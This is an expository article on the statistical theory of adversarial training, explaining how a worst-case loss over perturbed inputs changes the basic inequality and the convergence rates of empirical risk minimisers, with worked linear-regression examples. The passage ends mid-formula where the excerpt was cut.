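# Empirical risk minimisation with a worst-case loss over nearby inputs, and how it changes convergence rates

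## Empirical risk minimisation and the loss at the worst nearby input

Empirical risk minimisation is the standard way to fit a function to data. It chooses, from a given class of functions, the one with the smallest average error on the sample. Adversarial training replaces the error at each observed input with the largest error at any nearby input, so that the fitted function still predicts reasonably well when someone has tampered with an input. This change can affect how fast the fitted function improves as the sample grows, and in some problems it determines whether the function approaches the right answer.

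### The clean estimator and its rate

Take a sample of n independent pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) from one distribution, where each X is a list of d numbers, the inputs, and Y is a number to predict. The usual regression model is

Y = f*(X) + ξ,

where the regression function f* gives the mean of Y at each input and ξ is noise with mean zero. A loss function puts a number on the error of a single prediction; least squares, the running example here, uses (Y − f(X))². The risk of a function f is its expected loss on a new pair, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the sample. An empirical risk minimiser is a function in the class that makes

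(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))²

as small as possible. The class might hold all linear functions, or everything that a neural network of a given size can compute. The minimiser computed at the inputs as observed is the clean estimator.

Because of the noise, even f* has positive risk, so excess risk is defined as the estimator's risk minus the smallest risk in the class. With squared loss and f* in the class, the noise cancels and the excess risk of an estimator f̂ equals E(f̂(X) − f*(X))², its mean squared distance from f*. For least squares with unperturbed inputs, predicting almost as well as possible is therefore equivalent to being close to f*, but this equivalence fails under the worst-case loss.

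A convergence rate is how fast an error goes to zero as the sample size n grows, ignoring constant factors. Halving the error takes twice as much data at the rate n^(−1) and four times as much at n^(−1/2). The minimax rate is the best rate that any estimator can guarantee over a whole class of problems, and for regression it depends on how smooth f* is. For 0 < β ≤ 1, a function f has Hölder smoothness β if |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ C‖x − z‖^β for some constant C and all inputs x and z, so β = 1 means bounded slope. For larger β, f must have bounded derivatives up to order k, the largest integer strictly below β, and its derivatives of order k must satisfy the same inequality with exponent β − k.

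Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the best possible rate for such functions. In squared error it is

n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

A local average shows where the exponent comes from. For β up to 1, we can estimate f*(x) by averaging the Y values in a window of width w around x. Within the window, f* varies by about w^β, so the squared bias is about w^(2β). The window holds about n·w^d observations, so the variance is about 1/(n·w^d). The two are equal at w = n^(−1/(2β+d)), where each is of the order of Stone's rate. Above β = 1, a local polynomial has to replace the average. With β = 2 and d = 4, the exponent is 4/8, so a hundred times as many observations cut the squared error by a factor of 10. With d = 12, the exponent is 4/16, and the same increase cuts the error by a factor of only about 3.2. For the sup-norm error, the largest gap between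 estimate and truth at any input, n/log n replaces n in the rate. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, recover both versions as the case r = 0 of a rate that has a separate term for the size of the perturbation.

### Perturbation sets and dual norms

The perturbation set around an observed input x contains every input that an adversary may substitute for it. It is usually a ball, the set of all points x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, where r is the radius and the norm ‖·‖ defines distance. In two dimensions, the ball of the Euclidean norm ℓ₂ is a disc. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so its ball is a square with sides of length 2r. In d dimensions, the disc becomes a solid sphere and the square becomes a cube whose corners lie at Euclidean distance r√d from the centre. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, √d is 28, so an ℓ∞ adversary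 can move the input up to 28 times as far in Euclidean distance as an ℓ₂ adversary with the same r.

How much harm a shift can do to a linear prediction θ·x depends on the dual norm of the coefficient vector θ, the largest change in the prediction that an input shift of norm one can cause. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, work out the worst shift for the common norms. Take θ = (3, −4). Under ℓ₂ the worst shift runs parallel to θ and changes the prediction by 5, the Euclidean length of θ. Under ℓ∞ it moves both inputs by the full amount, each in the direction of its coefficient's sign, and the change is 3 + 4 = 7, the ℓ₁ norm. Under ℓ₁, where the movements of all inputs share one budget, it spends the whole budget on the larger coefficient and the change is 4. A shift of radius r does r times as much, and the adversary picks whichever sign increases the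 error, so the largest squared loss of a linear function over the ball is

(|Y − θ·X| + r × dual norm of θ)².

### The worst-case minimiser

The worst-case loss of a function f at a pair (X, Y) is the maximum of (Y − f(x′))² over the perturbation set around X, or of some other loss in place of the square. The worst-case minimiser is the function in the class with the smallest average worst-case loss on the sample:

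(1/n) Σᵢ max { (Yᵢ − f(x′))² : ‖x′ − Xᵢ‖ ≤ r }.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, gives clean and adversarial definitions that differ only in the maximum over nearby inputs. The adversarial risk is the expected worst-case loss on a new input-output pair. In this set-up, as Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) describe it in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, the learner sees uncorrupted examples, and the adversary then inspects the learned function and perturbs new inputs.

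Since the perturbation set contains the original input, adversarial risk is never below ordinary risk. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) also bound it from above in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*. If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the prediction, and the prediction by at most K per unit change in the input, then perturbations of size at most r raise the risk by at most L·K·r. The increase is therefore small for a flat function, and much of the effect of worst-case training is to flatten the estimator.

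The min-max form is older than its use in deep learning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald through robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up under the worst admissible data. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimised the worst-case residual when the data matrix is known only up to a bounded error. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that one such problem has the same solution as the lasso, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. Their problem limits the perturbation of each input variable across the whole sample, whereas adversarial training limits the perturbation of each observation. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*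 (2010) surveys these links between robustness and penalties. Neural networks entered this research with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that imperceptible changes to an image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction and named the altered images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast way to generate these examples and trained on them. A year later, Huang and colleagues wrote the training problem as a min-max, and Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, identified adversarial training with robust optimisation of the network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still calls adversarial training the dominant approach.

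Theorems about rates generally concern the exact minimiser, which training a network only approximates, so a trained network may fall short of a proved rate. The usual algorithm alternates between searching the perturbation set around each observation for the input with the highest loss and adjusting the network's parameters to reduce the loss at the inputs found. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, describes this procedure but analyses the global minimiser. The formula above solves the search exactly for a linear function, but for a network the search may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, although they grant that isolated higher maxima could exist. Practitioners also tend to stop the search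 early, and according to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a poor solution can send the parameter update in a misleading direction.

### Error against the observation and error against the truth

Researchers use two adversarial risks for regression. The first is the expectation of max (Y − f(x′))², which compares the prediction at the shifted input x′ with the observed value Y. The second is the expectation of max (f(x′) − f*(X))², which compares that prediction with the true regression function f* at the original input X. Peng and Yang explain the difference by what the adversary knows. In the first, the adversary has seen Y, including its noise, before choosing the shift. In the second, the adversary knows the regression function but not the noise, so picks the shift with the largest expected squared error given X.

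Minimising the adversarial risk against Y can give the wrong slope even in a simple linear example. Let X and ξ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + ξ, so that f*(x) = x. Set the perturbation radius to r = 0.1 and consider lines through the origin with slope b. For b between 0 and 2, the adversarial risk against Y is (1 − b)² + 1 + 0.2b + 0.01b², which is smallest at b = 0.9/1.01, or about 0.891, while the true slope is 1.

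| Slope | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk against Y | Adversarial risk against f*(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 1.000 | 1.210 | 0.010 |
| 0.891 | 1.012 | 1.198 | 0.039 |

The flatter line has the lower worst-case loss when the target is Y, but the true line has the lower one when the target is f*(X). The term 0.2b causes this difference. An adversary who has seen the noise always pushes the prediction further from Y, so the noise and the shift add up before squaring. The square then includes their product, which a smaller slope reduces. If the adversary doesn't know the noise, that product averages out.

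Peng and Yang note that, with absolute loss, the adversarial risk against Y is at most the adversarial risk against f*(X) plus the mean absolute noise. An estimator with a small error against the truth therefore also does well against the better-informed adversary, up to a term for the noise. The converse needs more care, as the table shows.

Classification has a similar split. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) collects the competing definitions and points out that under several of them, even a classifier with the lowest possible error rate can have positive adversarial risk. This is because a small shift can move an input across the true boundary, where the correct label changes and the prediction changes with it. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) avoids this by counting a shift only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the shifted input the same label as the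 original. The regression risk against f*(X) makes no such exception. It keeps the correct answer fixed at its value for the original input, so even f* has a risk of 0.010 in the table.

### Three meanings of "rate"

A rate for adversarial training may describe any of three errors, and two results that seem to conflict may simply describe different ones.

Learning theory mostly studies the excess adversarial risk, which is the adversarial risk of the estimator (normally measured against Y) minus the smallest adversarial risk in the class. The benchmark is therefore the best function in the class for the given radius, which need not be f*. Bahmani gives n^(−1/2) as the typical rate under regularity conditions. In the coin example, the excess adversarial risk of the worst-case minimiser goes to zero because its slope approaches 0.891.

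Statisticians who want to recover the regression function measure the distance from the estimate to f*, as either a mean squared distance or a sup-norm error. In the coin example, the squared distance settles near 0.012 however large the sample. Liu and colleagues' bounds for neural networks show the same difference between adversarial risk and ordinary error. With one input and β = 1, and ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the excess adversarial risk for losses of bounded slope is n^(−1/5) + r·n^(−3/5), which vanishes for any fixed radius r. Their bound on the ordinary excess risk of the same estimator is n^(−1/5) + r, which levels off at r. For squared loss, their bound on the L₂ distance to f* is n^(−2/7) + r·n^(2/7), which goes to zero only if r shrinks faster than n^(−2/7). At a fixed radius this last bound grows with n and so guarantees nothing, but because it is only an upper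 bound, the error itself may not grow.

The minimax results of Peng and Yang concern the adversarial risk against f*(X), which includes both the estimation error and how much f* varies within the perturbation set. At a fixed radius, this risk cannot go to zero for a whole smoothness class, since some functions in the class vary within the ball. A small mean squared distance also doesn't guarantee a small adversarial risk. Peng and Yang take f* = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, a radius of e^(−n), and an estimator that is badly wrong at roughly e^n equally spaced points and accurate everywhere else. Those points have total length zero, so the mean squared distance can still converge at the best possible rate. But every perturbation set contains one of them, so the adversarial risk does not converge, even though the radius shrinks exponentially fast.

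## How the maximum changes the basic inequality

Most proofs of convergence rates for an empirical risk minimiser start from the fact that its average loss on the sample is no larger than that of any other function in the class. For squared loss, expanding the squares gives the basic inequality, which bounds the estimator's distance from f*. The worst-case minimiser has the same property for the worst-case loss, but the expansion then produces extra terms, one of which does not shrink as the sample grows.

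### The clean inequality and the rate it gives

Let f̂ be the clean estimator and f any competitor in the class. Then

(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f̂(Xᵢ))² ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))².

Substitute Yᵢ = f*(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ and expand. The average of ξᵢ² appears on both sides and cancels. With ‖g‖²ₙ as shorthand for (1/n) Σᵢ g(Xᵢ)², the mean square of a function over the sample, what remains is

‖f̂ − f*‖²ₙ ≤ ‖f − f*‖²ₙ + (2/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ (f̂(Xᵢ) − f(Xᵢ)).

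The first term on the right is the competitor's own error, which is zero if the class contains f* and we take f = f*. The second is the noise term. For a function g fixed in advance, (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ g(Xᵢ) averages n independent terms with mean zero, so its typical size is σ‖g‖ₙ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. But f̂ depends on the noise, because the minimisation tends to select functions that happen to match it. A valid bound therefore has to hold for every function in the class at once, and it grows with the complexity of the class.

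Suppose the class has N functions, one of them f*, and the noise is Gaussian. The largest of N such averages is at most about √(2 log N) times its typical size. Writing Δ for ‖f̂ − f*‖ₙ, the basic inequality becomes

Δ² ≤ 2σΔ √(2 log N / n).

Dividing by Δ and squaring gives Δ² ≤ 8σ² log N / n. Treating the Δ on the right as a constant would give a bound on Δ² of order only n^(−1/2). For a linear function with k coefficients, k replaces log N. For functions of smoothness β, a finite grid can approximate the whole class to within ε, and the logarithm of the grid's size is of order ε^(−d/β). The squared error is then of order ε² + ε^(−d/β)/n. The two terms balance at ε = n^(−β/(2β+d)), which gives Stone's rate. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) organises many such proofs into three steps: deriving a basic inequality, bounding the random term more tightly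 as the estimator nears its target, and solving an inequality with the error on both sides.

### The worst-case inequality

The worst-case version needs only elementary algebra and holds for any perturbation set. Take a function f and an observed input X, and let a and b be the smallest and largest values of f on the perturbation set around X. The mid-value is m = (a + b)/2 and the half-spread is w = (b − a)/2. Whatever Y is, the value of f farthest from it is a or b, at a distance of |Y − m| + w. Hence

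max (Y − f(x′))² = (|Y − m| + w)² = (Y − m)² + 2w|Y − m| + w².

If f ranges from 2 to 3 near X and Y = 4, then the mid-value m is 2.5 and the half-spread w is 0.5. The largest error is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is the distance from 4 to 2. For a linear function and a ball centred at X, m is θ·X and w is r times the dual norm of θ, so the identity reduces to the dual-norm formula given earlier. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula throughout.

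Only (Y − m)² resembles the clean loss. Averaged over the sample, the other two terms form a penalty on local variation,

P(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ (2wᵢ|Yᵢ − mᵢ| + wᵢ²),

where mᵢ and wᵢ are the mid-value and half-spread of f around Xᵢ. Now let f̂ be the worst-case minimiser, with mid-value m̂ and half-spread ŵ. Its average worst-case loss is no larger than that of a competitor f, so

(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ))² + P(f̂) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))² + P(f).

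Substituting for Yᵢ and cancelling the average of ξᵢ², as before, gives the worst-case basic inequality:

‖m̂ − f*‖²ₙ + P(f̂) ≤ ‖m − f*‖²ₙ + P(f) + (2/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ (m̂(Xᵢ) − m(Xᵢ)).

When r = 0, every half-spread is zero and every mid-value equals the value at Xᵢ, so the inequality reduces to the clean one. When r > 0, four things change.

The left side measures the error of the estimator's mid-value m̂, which may differ from the estimator f̂ itself. Since f̂(X) lies between the minimum and maximum of f̂ over the ball around X, it is within ŵ(X) of m̂(X). For a linear function the two are equal, and for a function with bounded second derivatives they differ by at most order r². The difference is larger at a sharp peak. For example, the function −|x| is 0 at x = 0 but ranges from −r to 0 over the ball around that point, so its mid-value there is −r/2.

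The penalty P(f) on the right is also new, and it is positive even when the competitor is the truth. Suppose that the class contains f* and that f* changes by at most K per unit of distance. Its half-spread is then at most Kr, and |Y − m| is at most |ξ| + Kr, so

P(f*) ≤ 2Kr · (1/n) Σᵢ |ξᵢ| + 3K²r².

As n grows, the mean of the signed noise converges to zero, but the mean of |ξᵢ| converges to a positive value, about 0.8σ for Gaussian noise. The leading part of the penalty is thus a product of the radius, the slope of f* and the size of the noise. If the data are noiseless, only the r² part remains, and if f* is flat around every observed input, the whole penalty is zero. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) states the linear case as a lemma. The extra terms there are 2r times the mean absolute noise times the dual norm of the true coefficients,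 plus r² times the square of that dual norm. Imaizumi avoids the term in r by replacing each Yᵢ with a smoothed estimate of f* at the shifted input.

A third difference is that the noise term now multiplies the noise by mid-values, so its size depends on how well the local maxima and minima of functions in the class can match the noise. Two functions may agree at every observed input and still have different extremes nearby. For many classes, this does not worsen the bound on the noise term. If two functions differ by at most ε everywhere, so do their local maxima, local minima and mid-values. A finite set of functions that approximates a smoothness class to within ε everywhere therefore approximates its mid-values equally well, with no additional members. Linear functions have mid-values equal to their values at the observed inputs, so their noise term does not change at all. The bound can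 be much worse for a class that is simple only in its behaviour at single points, as some classes of classifiers are.

Finally, the left side now limits how much the estimator varies near the observed inputs, since P(f̂) is at least the average of ŵ². The clean inequality has no such term, so a clean estimator can satisfy it and still vary greatly between observations. The new left side also bounds the adversarial error against the truth. Replacing Y with f*(X) in the identity above shows that the largest squared distance between f̂(x′) and f*(X) is (|f*(X) − m̂(X)| + ŵ(X))², which is at most 2(f*(X) − m̂(X))² + 2ŵ(X)². The sample average of this bound is at most twice the left side. Extending the bound to new inputs requires a separate argument about the class.

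### When the squared error is of order r and when it is of order r²

The quickest way to use the worst-case inequality is to set f = f* and drop P(f̂), which is never negative. This bounds the squared error of the mid-value by the noise term plus P(f*), whose leading part is of order r. By this bound, a linear function with finitely many coefficients keeps its clean rate of 1/n only if r is of order 1/n or smaller.

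This bound is crude because P(f̂) is nearly as large as P(f*) when f̂ is near f*, so that most of the penalty cancels. The calculation is simple for a linear function with a fixed number k of coefficients. Let θ* be the true coefficients, θ̂ the worst-case estimate and D the Euclidean distance between them. The difference in penalties is

P(f*) − P(f̂) = 2r [ ‖θ*‖_* · mean|ξᵢ| − ‖θ̂‖_* · mean|Yᵢ − θ̂·Xᵢ| ] + r² ( ‖θ*‖_*² − ‖θ̂‖_*² ),

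where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. If the coefficients and inputs are bounded, moving the coefficients by D changes both the dual norm and the mean absolute residual by at most a constant times D. For r up to 1, the difference in penalties is therefore at most a constant times rD. The noise term is at most of order σD√(k/n). If the observed inputs vary in every direction, the squared prediction error on the left is at least a constant c times D². Altogether,

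cD² ≤ C (rD + σD√(k/n))

for some constant C. Dividing by D, as in the clean case, bounds D by a multiple of r + σ√(k/n), so the squared error is of order r² + σ²k/n. The adversary leaves the clean rate intact as long as r is at most of order n^(−1/2), a much weaker requirement than 1/n.

The coin example from the previous section, where the noise is always +1 or −1 and the true slope is 1, shows how much the crude bound overstates the error. With unlimited data, the worst-case minimiser has slope (1 − r)/(1 + r²), while the crude bound on its squared error is P(f*) = 2r + r².

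| Radius r | Crude bound on the squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.00010 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0000010 |

Each tenfold cut in the radius reduces the bound by a factor of about 10 and the error by a factor of about 100. Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, prove the matching result for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. If the number of coefficients is fixed and the radius r shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2), the error in the coefficients is of order r. Their conditions also include a non-zero true coefficient vector and a risk that curves upwards in every direction around it.

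The cancellation argument does not carry over automatically to larger classes. With more coefficients than observations, θ̂ can move away from θ* without changing any prediction on the sample, so the squared prediction error no longer bounds D². For flexible functions, the penalty depends on slopes, so a small distance between f̂ and f* does not by itself make their penalties close. For example, sin(kx)/k approaches zero as k grows, but its slope still reaches 1.

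For smooth functions, the worst-case minimiser can be compared with the best possible estimator, which may be a different one. Peng and Yang measure adversarial risk against f*(X) and find that, for β above 1, the adversary leaves the minimax rate unchanged while r is at most n^(−β/(2β+d)), that is, while r² is no larger than the clean squared error. With β = 2, d = 4 and 10,000 observations, and ignoring constants, r can be as large as 0.1. If the adversary added an error of order r instead of r², r could be no larger than 0.01.

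### Small radii and the gradient penalty

When r is small and f is smooth, the half-spread is close to r times the dual norm of the gradient of f. Xie and Huo state the general version, which does not depend on squared loss. If h(Z) is the loss as a function of the input Z, then

E max h(Z + Δ) = E h(Z) + r · E‖∇h(Z)‖_* + o(r),

where the maximum is over shifts Δ of size at most r and o(r) is a remainder that becomes negligible relative to r as r goes to zero. The worst-case loss is thus the clean loss plus r times the mean dual norm of the loss gradient. The result requires h to be differentiable with a uniformly continuous gradient, and the dual norm of that gradient to have a finite mean.

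A shift Δ changes h by the inner product of Δ with the gradient at some point between Z and Z + Δ. If the gradient there were the same as at Z, the largest possible change would be exactly r‖∇h(Z)‖_*. Because the gradient is uniformly continuous, the two gradients differ by at most an amount that goes to zero with r and does not depend on Z.

For squared loss, the gradient with respect to the input is −2(Y − f(x))∇f(x), so the first-order penalty is

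2r · E( |Y − f(X)| · ‖∇f(X)‖_* ).

This corresponds to the term 2w|Y − m| in P(f), with r‖∇f(X)‖_* in place of the half-spread. For a linear function, the remainder is exactly r² times the squared dual norm of θ.

The expansion explains why worst-case training resembles a penalty on steep functions, but it is easy to misapply. It describes a single function as r goes to zero, whereas minimisation compares many functions at a fixed r. Xie and Huo therefore also state it for a linear predictor whose coefficients lie in a closed and bounded set. A more flexible class may contain functions that vary over distances much shorter than r, such as f(x) = 0.01 sin(1000x) when r = 0.1. The true half-spread of this function is 0.01 everywhere, but the expansion gives 1 at the steepest points, where the slope is 10, and zero at the peaks. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output the larger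 of their input and zero, also fall outside the stated conditions because their gradients jump at kinks.

The factor |Y − f(X)| creates a further exception. A function that passes through every observation has zero residuals on the sample, so its first-order penalty is zero however steep it is. The exact identity still includes a penalty of w² at each observation, a term of order r² that the expansion leaves out.

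### Other losses and the gap between sample and true risk

The inequalities so far rely on expanding a square. For other losses, including those used in classification, the usual argument compares risks directly. Let R be the adversarial risk, Rₙ the average worst-case loss on the sample and f₀ the function in the class with the smallest adversarial risk. Adding and subtracting the sample risks gives

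R(f̂) − R(f₀) = [R(f̂) − Rₙ(f̂)] + [Rₙ(f̂) − Rₙ(f₀)] + [Rₙ(f₀) − R(f₀)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because f̂ minimises Rₙ. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap between sample risk and true risk over the class. The excess adversarial risk is therefore at most twice that gap.

Van der Laan proves the underlying inequality for a general loss. A worst-case loss is also a function of one observation and one candidate f, so every step of the proof still holds. No term of order r appears because the benchmark is f₀ rather than f*, and f₀ is also penalised for local variation.

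The maximum can change the size of the gap. A standard bound on the gap uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses of the functions in a class can match random signs on the sample. *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) reduces the problem for the worst-case loss to one about ordinary losses on a larger sample. It covers the perturbation set with a grid fine enough that the loss hardly changes between neighbouring points, and replaces each observation with one perturbed copy for every grid point. Provided the loss changes at a bounded rate as the perturbation changes, a finite collection of functions that approximates the ordinary losses at all these copies also approximates the worst-case losses at the original observations.

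For many classes, the bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the larger sample's size. With 60,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels and a grid of ten positions per pixel, each image has 10^784 copies, yet the square root of the logarithm rises only from about 3.3 to about 43. This factor grows like √d when the adversary can change each of the d input coordinates separately. Mustafa and colleagues also treat an adversary who can only rotate or shear an image, a choice described by four numbers, and d then appears only inside logarithms. In both cases, for a fixed class and a fixed perturbation set, the bound falls as n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors.

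### Rates faster than n^(−1/2)

The largest gap cannot fall faster than n^(−1/2) unless every function in the class has a constant loss. Even for a single function fixed in advance, the average loss on n observations typically differs from its expected value by the standard deviation of the loss divided by √n. *Deep learning* (2021), a statistical survey of the field, gives the same lower bound for the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

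Faster rates are possible because excess risk compares two functions on the same sample. If f̂ and f₀ make similar predictions, their losses rise and fall together, and most of the fluctuation cancels in the difference. The Bernstein condition makes this precise by requiring, for some constant c and every f in the class,

Var( loss of f − loss of f₀ ) ≤ c · ( R(f) − R(f₀) ).

If E is the excess risk, the random difference that bounds it is typically at most √(cE/n). Solving E ≤ √(cE/n) gives E ≤ c/n, plus a complexity term if the class is rich. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) also covers weaker versions of the inequality, in which the excess risk on the right is raised to a power s between 0 and 1. The same calculation then gives a rate of n^(−1/(2−s)), which is between the slow rate n^(−1/2) and the fast rate 1/n.

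The condition has to concern the difference between two losses because, as *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) points out, the loss itself may have a large variance even when the excess risk is small. This can happen in classification with noisy labels, where even the best classifier is sometimes wrong. For clean least squares over a finite class, *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) shows that a bound through the largest gap gives a statistical term of n^(−1/4) in the mean absolute error, and that comparing the functions in pairs improves this to n^(−1/2).

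Clean squared loss meets the condition when the outputs are bounded and the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The usual proof, which van der Laan sets out, shows that the variance of the loss difference is at most a multiple of the mean squared distance between f and f₀, and that the excess risk is at least a multiple of the same distance. This distance no longer works with a worst-case loss, because it compares the functions only at unshifted inputs.

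The proof can be repaired with a different distance. Let u_f = max |Y − f(x′)| be the worst-case residual of f, so that the worst-case squared loss is u_f², and write u₀ for the worst-case residual of f₀. For t between 0 and 1, let g = (1 − t)f₀ + tf, which belongs to the class because the class is convex. At each shifted input, the residual of g is at most the same weighted average of the residuals of f₀ and f. The maximum preserves this, so u_g ≤ (1 − t)u₀ + t·u_f. Squaring gives

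u_g² ≤ (1 − t)u₀² + t·u_f² − t(1 − t)(u_f − u₀)².

Now take expectations. Since f₀ has the smallest adversarial risk in the class, the left side averages to at least R(f₀). Rearranging, dividing by t and letting t go to zero yields

R(f) − R(f₀) ≥ E(u_f − u₀)².

The two losses differ by (u_f + u₀)(u_f − u₀). If no worst-case residual exceeds B, this difference is at most 2B|u_f − u₀| in absolute value, so its variance is at most 4B² E(u_f − u₀)². The Bernstein condition therefore holds with c = 4B².

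Worst-case squared loss thus still satisfies the variance condition over a convex class at any radius. The formula for c is the same as for clean squared loss, although B may grow with r. In the coin example, the estimated slope differs from its limit by an error of order n^(−1/2). The excess adversarial risk is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls at the fast rate of 1/n.

Neural networks of a given size do not form a convex class, because the average of two networks generally needs a larger network. *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (2022) notes that outside convex problems the variance condition may fail for some data distributions. This can happen even without an adversary. Suppose a class contains only the constants 1 and −1, and Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both functions have the same risk, but their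 squared losses differ by 4 or −4, so the variance of the difference is 16 while the excess risk is zero. Liu and colleagues obtain a better rate for networks with squared loss than with a general loss of bounded slope, but they attribute it to a better bound on the error from approximating the target with a network, not to a variance condition.

The condition also holds, with or without convexity, when some function in the class has zero risk. The loss of f₀ is then zero, so the excess loss equals the loss itself, and a loss between 0 and B has a variance of at most B times its mean. The maximum of such losses over a perturbation set is also between 0 and B, so the same bound holds for the worst-case loss. Imaizumi uses this fact for the largest squared distance between f and f* over a perturbation set. In a related result for certain smooth classification losses, Mustafa and colleagues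 prove that the gap between adversarial risk and worst-case training error is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, when that training error is zero. Otherwise their bound includes a term proportional to the square root of the training error divided by n. A zero worst-case error requires one function to fit the observed label at every point of every perturbation set, which is impossible if the sets around two differently labelled inputs overlap. The risk also cannot be zero in regression with noise.

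## Linear regression with few coefficients: a radius that shrinks with the sample

By the cancellation argument, a linear model with a fixed number of coefficients keeps its clean rate under worst-case training as long as the radius r is at most of order n^(−1/2). For such a model, we can also calculate the distribution of the estimator's error and how far the perturbation moves the estimator.

### Resemblance to the lasso and ridge regression

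For a linear prediction θ·X, the worst-case squared loss is (|Y − θ·X| + r‖θ‖_*)², where ‖θ‖_* is the dual norm of the coefficients. Averaged over the sample, this is

(mean squared residual) + 2r‖θ‖_* · (mean absolute residual) + r²‖θ‖_*².

This is convex in θ, so a standard solver finds the exact minimiser. Under ℓ∞ perturbation the dual norm is the ℓ₁ norm, which is the lasso's penalty. Under ℓ₂ it is the Euclidean norm, which ridge regression squares for its penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten input variables. As they increased the radius, the ℓ∞ coefficients followed almost the same paths as the lasso's. The ℓ₂ coefficients resembled those of ridge regression, except that they reached exactly zero at a finite radius. Unlike the lasso and ridge regression, worst-case training multiplies the penalty by the mean absolute residual,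 so noisier data lead to more shrinkage at the same r.

### One slope, with and without noise

Let X and the noise ξ be independent standard normal variables and let Y = X + ξ, so that the true slope is 1. For a line through the origin with slope b, the residual is (1 − b)X + ξ. It is normal with variance s² = (1 − b)² + 1, and its mean absolute value is s√(2/π), or about 0.798s. The adversarial risk against Y is therefore

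s² + 2r|b|s√(2/π) + r²b².

At r = 0.1, it is smallest at b ≈ 0.917. Lowering the slope from 1 by a small amount u raises the mean squared residual by u² but reduces the middle term by about 1.6ru. When u is small enough, the reduction is larger than the increase, and the best u is close to 0.8r.

The squared bias of this slope is about 0.0069. The clean estimator is unbiased and has a variance of about 1/n, so once n passes roughly 145, the worst-case minimiser's squared bias alone exceeds the clean estimator's mean squared error. At r = 0.01, this happens only once n passes about 15,600, consistent with the n^(−1/2) threshold for r.

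As in the coin example, the flatter slope is correct for minimising the adversarial risk against Y, even though it misestimates f*.

Without noise, the bias disappears for small radii. The residual is then (1 − b)X, and the adversarial risk is

(1 − b)² + 2r|b||1 − b|√(2/π) + r²b².

At b = 1 the first two terms are zero. Lowering the slope by u reduces the last term by about 2r²u, but it also creates residuals that the adversary can enlarge, which adds about 1.6ru to the loss. The reduction is larger than the increase only if r is above √(2/π), or about 0.80. The minimiser therefore stays at exactly 1 until r reaches that value, then falls to zero at r ≈ 1.25.

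The contrast comes from the mean absolute residual. Without noise, it has a sharp minimum of zero at the true slope, so even a small move away from the truth raises it in proportion. With noise, it is already positive at the truth and barely changes nearby, so the adversary has residuals to enlarge at any slope, and a flatter line reduces the damage. The best slope changes smoothly between the two cases. At r = 0.1, it rises from 0.917 to 0.990 as the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.1. Noise also makes the best slope reach zero at a smaller r. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, for a sample, the zero solution is optimal when r is at least ‖ΣᵢXᵢYᵢ‖ / Σᵢ|Yᵢ|, which here tends to about 0.89 as the sample grows.

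### Three ways for the radius to shrink

Xie and Huo set r = η/n^γ for positive constants η and γ and find the limiting distribution of the worst-case minimiser θ̂ under ℓ∞ perturbation. Its error shrinks as n^(−min(1/2, γ)). For linear regression with symmetric noise that is independent of the inputs, the error multiplied by n^(min(1/2, γ)) converges to the vector u that minimises

−G·u + ½uᵀHu + ηm ( Σ sign(θ*ⱼ)uⱼ + Σ |uⱼ| ).

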